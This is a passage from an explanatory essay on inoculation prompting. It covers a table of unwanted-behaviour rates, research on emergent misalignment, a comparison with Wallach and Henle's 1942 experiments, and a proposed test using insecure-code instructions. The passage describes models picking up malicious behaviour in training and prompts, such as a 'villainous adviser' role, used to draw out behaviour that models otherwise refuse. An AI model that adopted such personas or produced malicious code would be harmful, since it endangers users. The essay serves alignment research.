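| Instruction during training | Unwanted behaviour under that instruction before training | Unwanted behaviour after training, with no instruction |
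|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| One the model mostly ignores | 10% | 81% |
| One the model mostly follows | 80% | 11% |

The instruction the model follows protects it because 80 per cent is already close to 90. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. Developers can therefore try many instructions without training on each, and pick the most promising.

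Such an instruction can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, in experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten new wordings and got the best results by asking the model to play a villainous and wicked adviser. With false documents, too, asking the model to play a part worked when a plainer label did not.

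### Instructions to people and instructions to models

Inoculation prompting looks a little like Wallach and Henle's change of instructions. The developers keep the training answers but change the instruction, and the model then behaves differently. Both also separate learning from performance, because the model can still produce the malicious behaviour when given the right prompt.

But Wallach and Henle's subjects were still following their instructions when they chose their second answers, whereas developers remove the inoculating instruction before the test. The method succeeds if the behaviour disappears with the instruction. In a closer human experiment, actors would rehearse a cruel character for a month, and researchers would then observe whether they had become crueller at home.

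The instructions also differ in that people in 1942 were told a right answer would be useful again, while the inoculated model is asked to behave badly now. Training changes the model's parameters whatever the instruction, so the instruction can only affect the size of the change and which prompts the change carries over to. The experiments with false documents show that a statement may have little effect, even when the model can interpret it correctly if asked.

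In the table, the instruction works only by making the bad answers more likely in advance, which requires no understanding. An inoculated language model might instead understand its bad answers as obedience to a request, and so not take them as a sign of how to behave in general. To separate the two explanations, developers could find two instructions that elicit insecure code equally often before training, one giving an innocent reason, such as a lesson on security flaws, and the other a malicious reason. If the model became more malicious after training with one than with the other, the stated reason would matter in itself.
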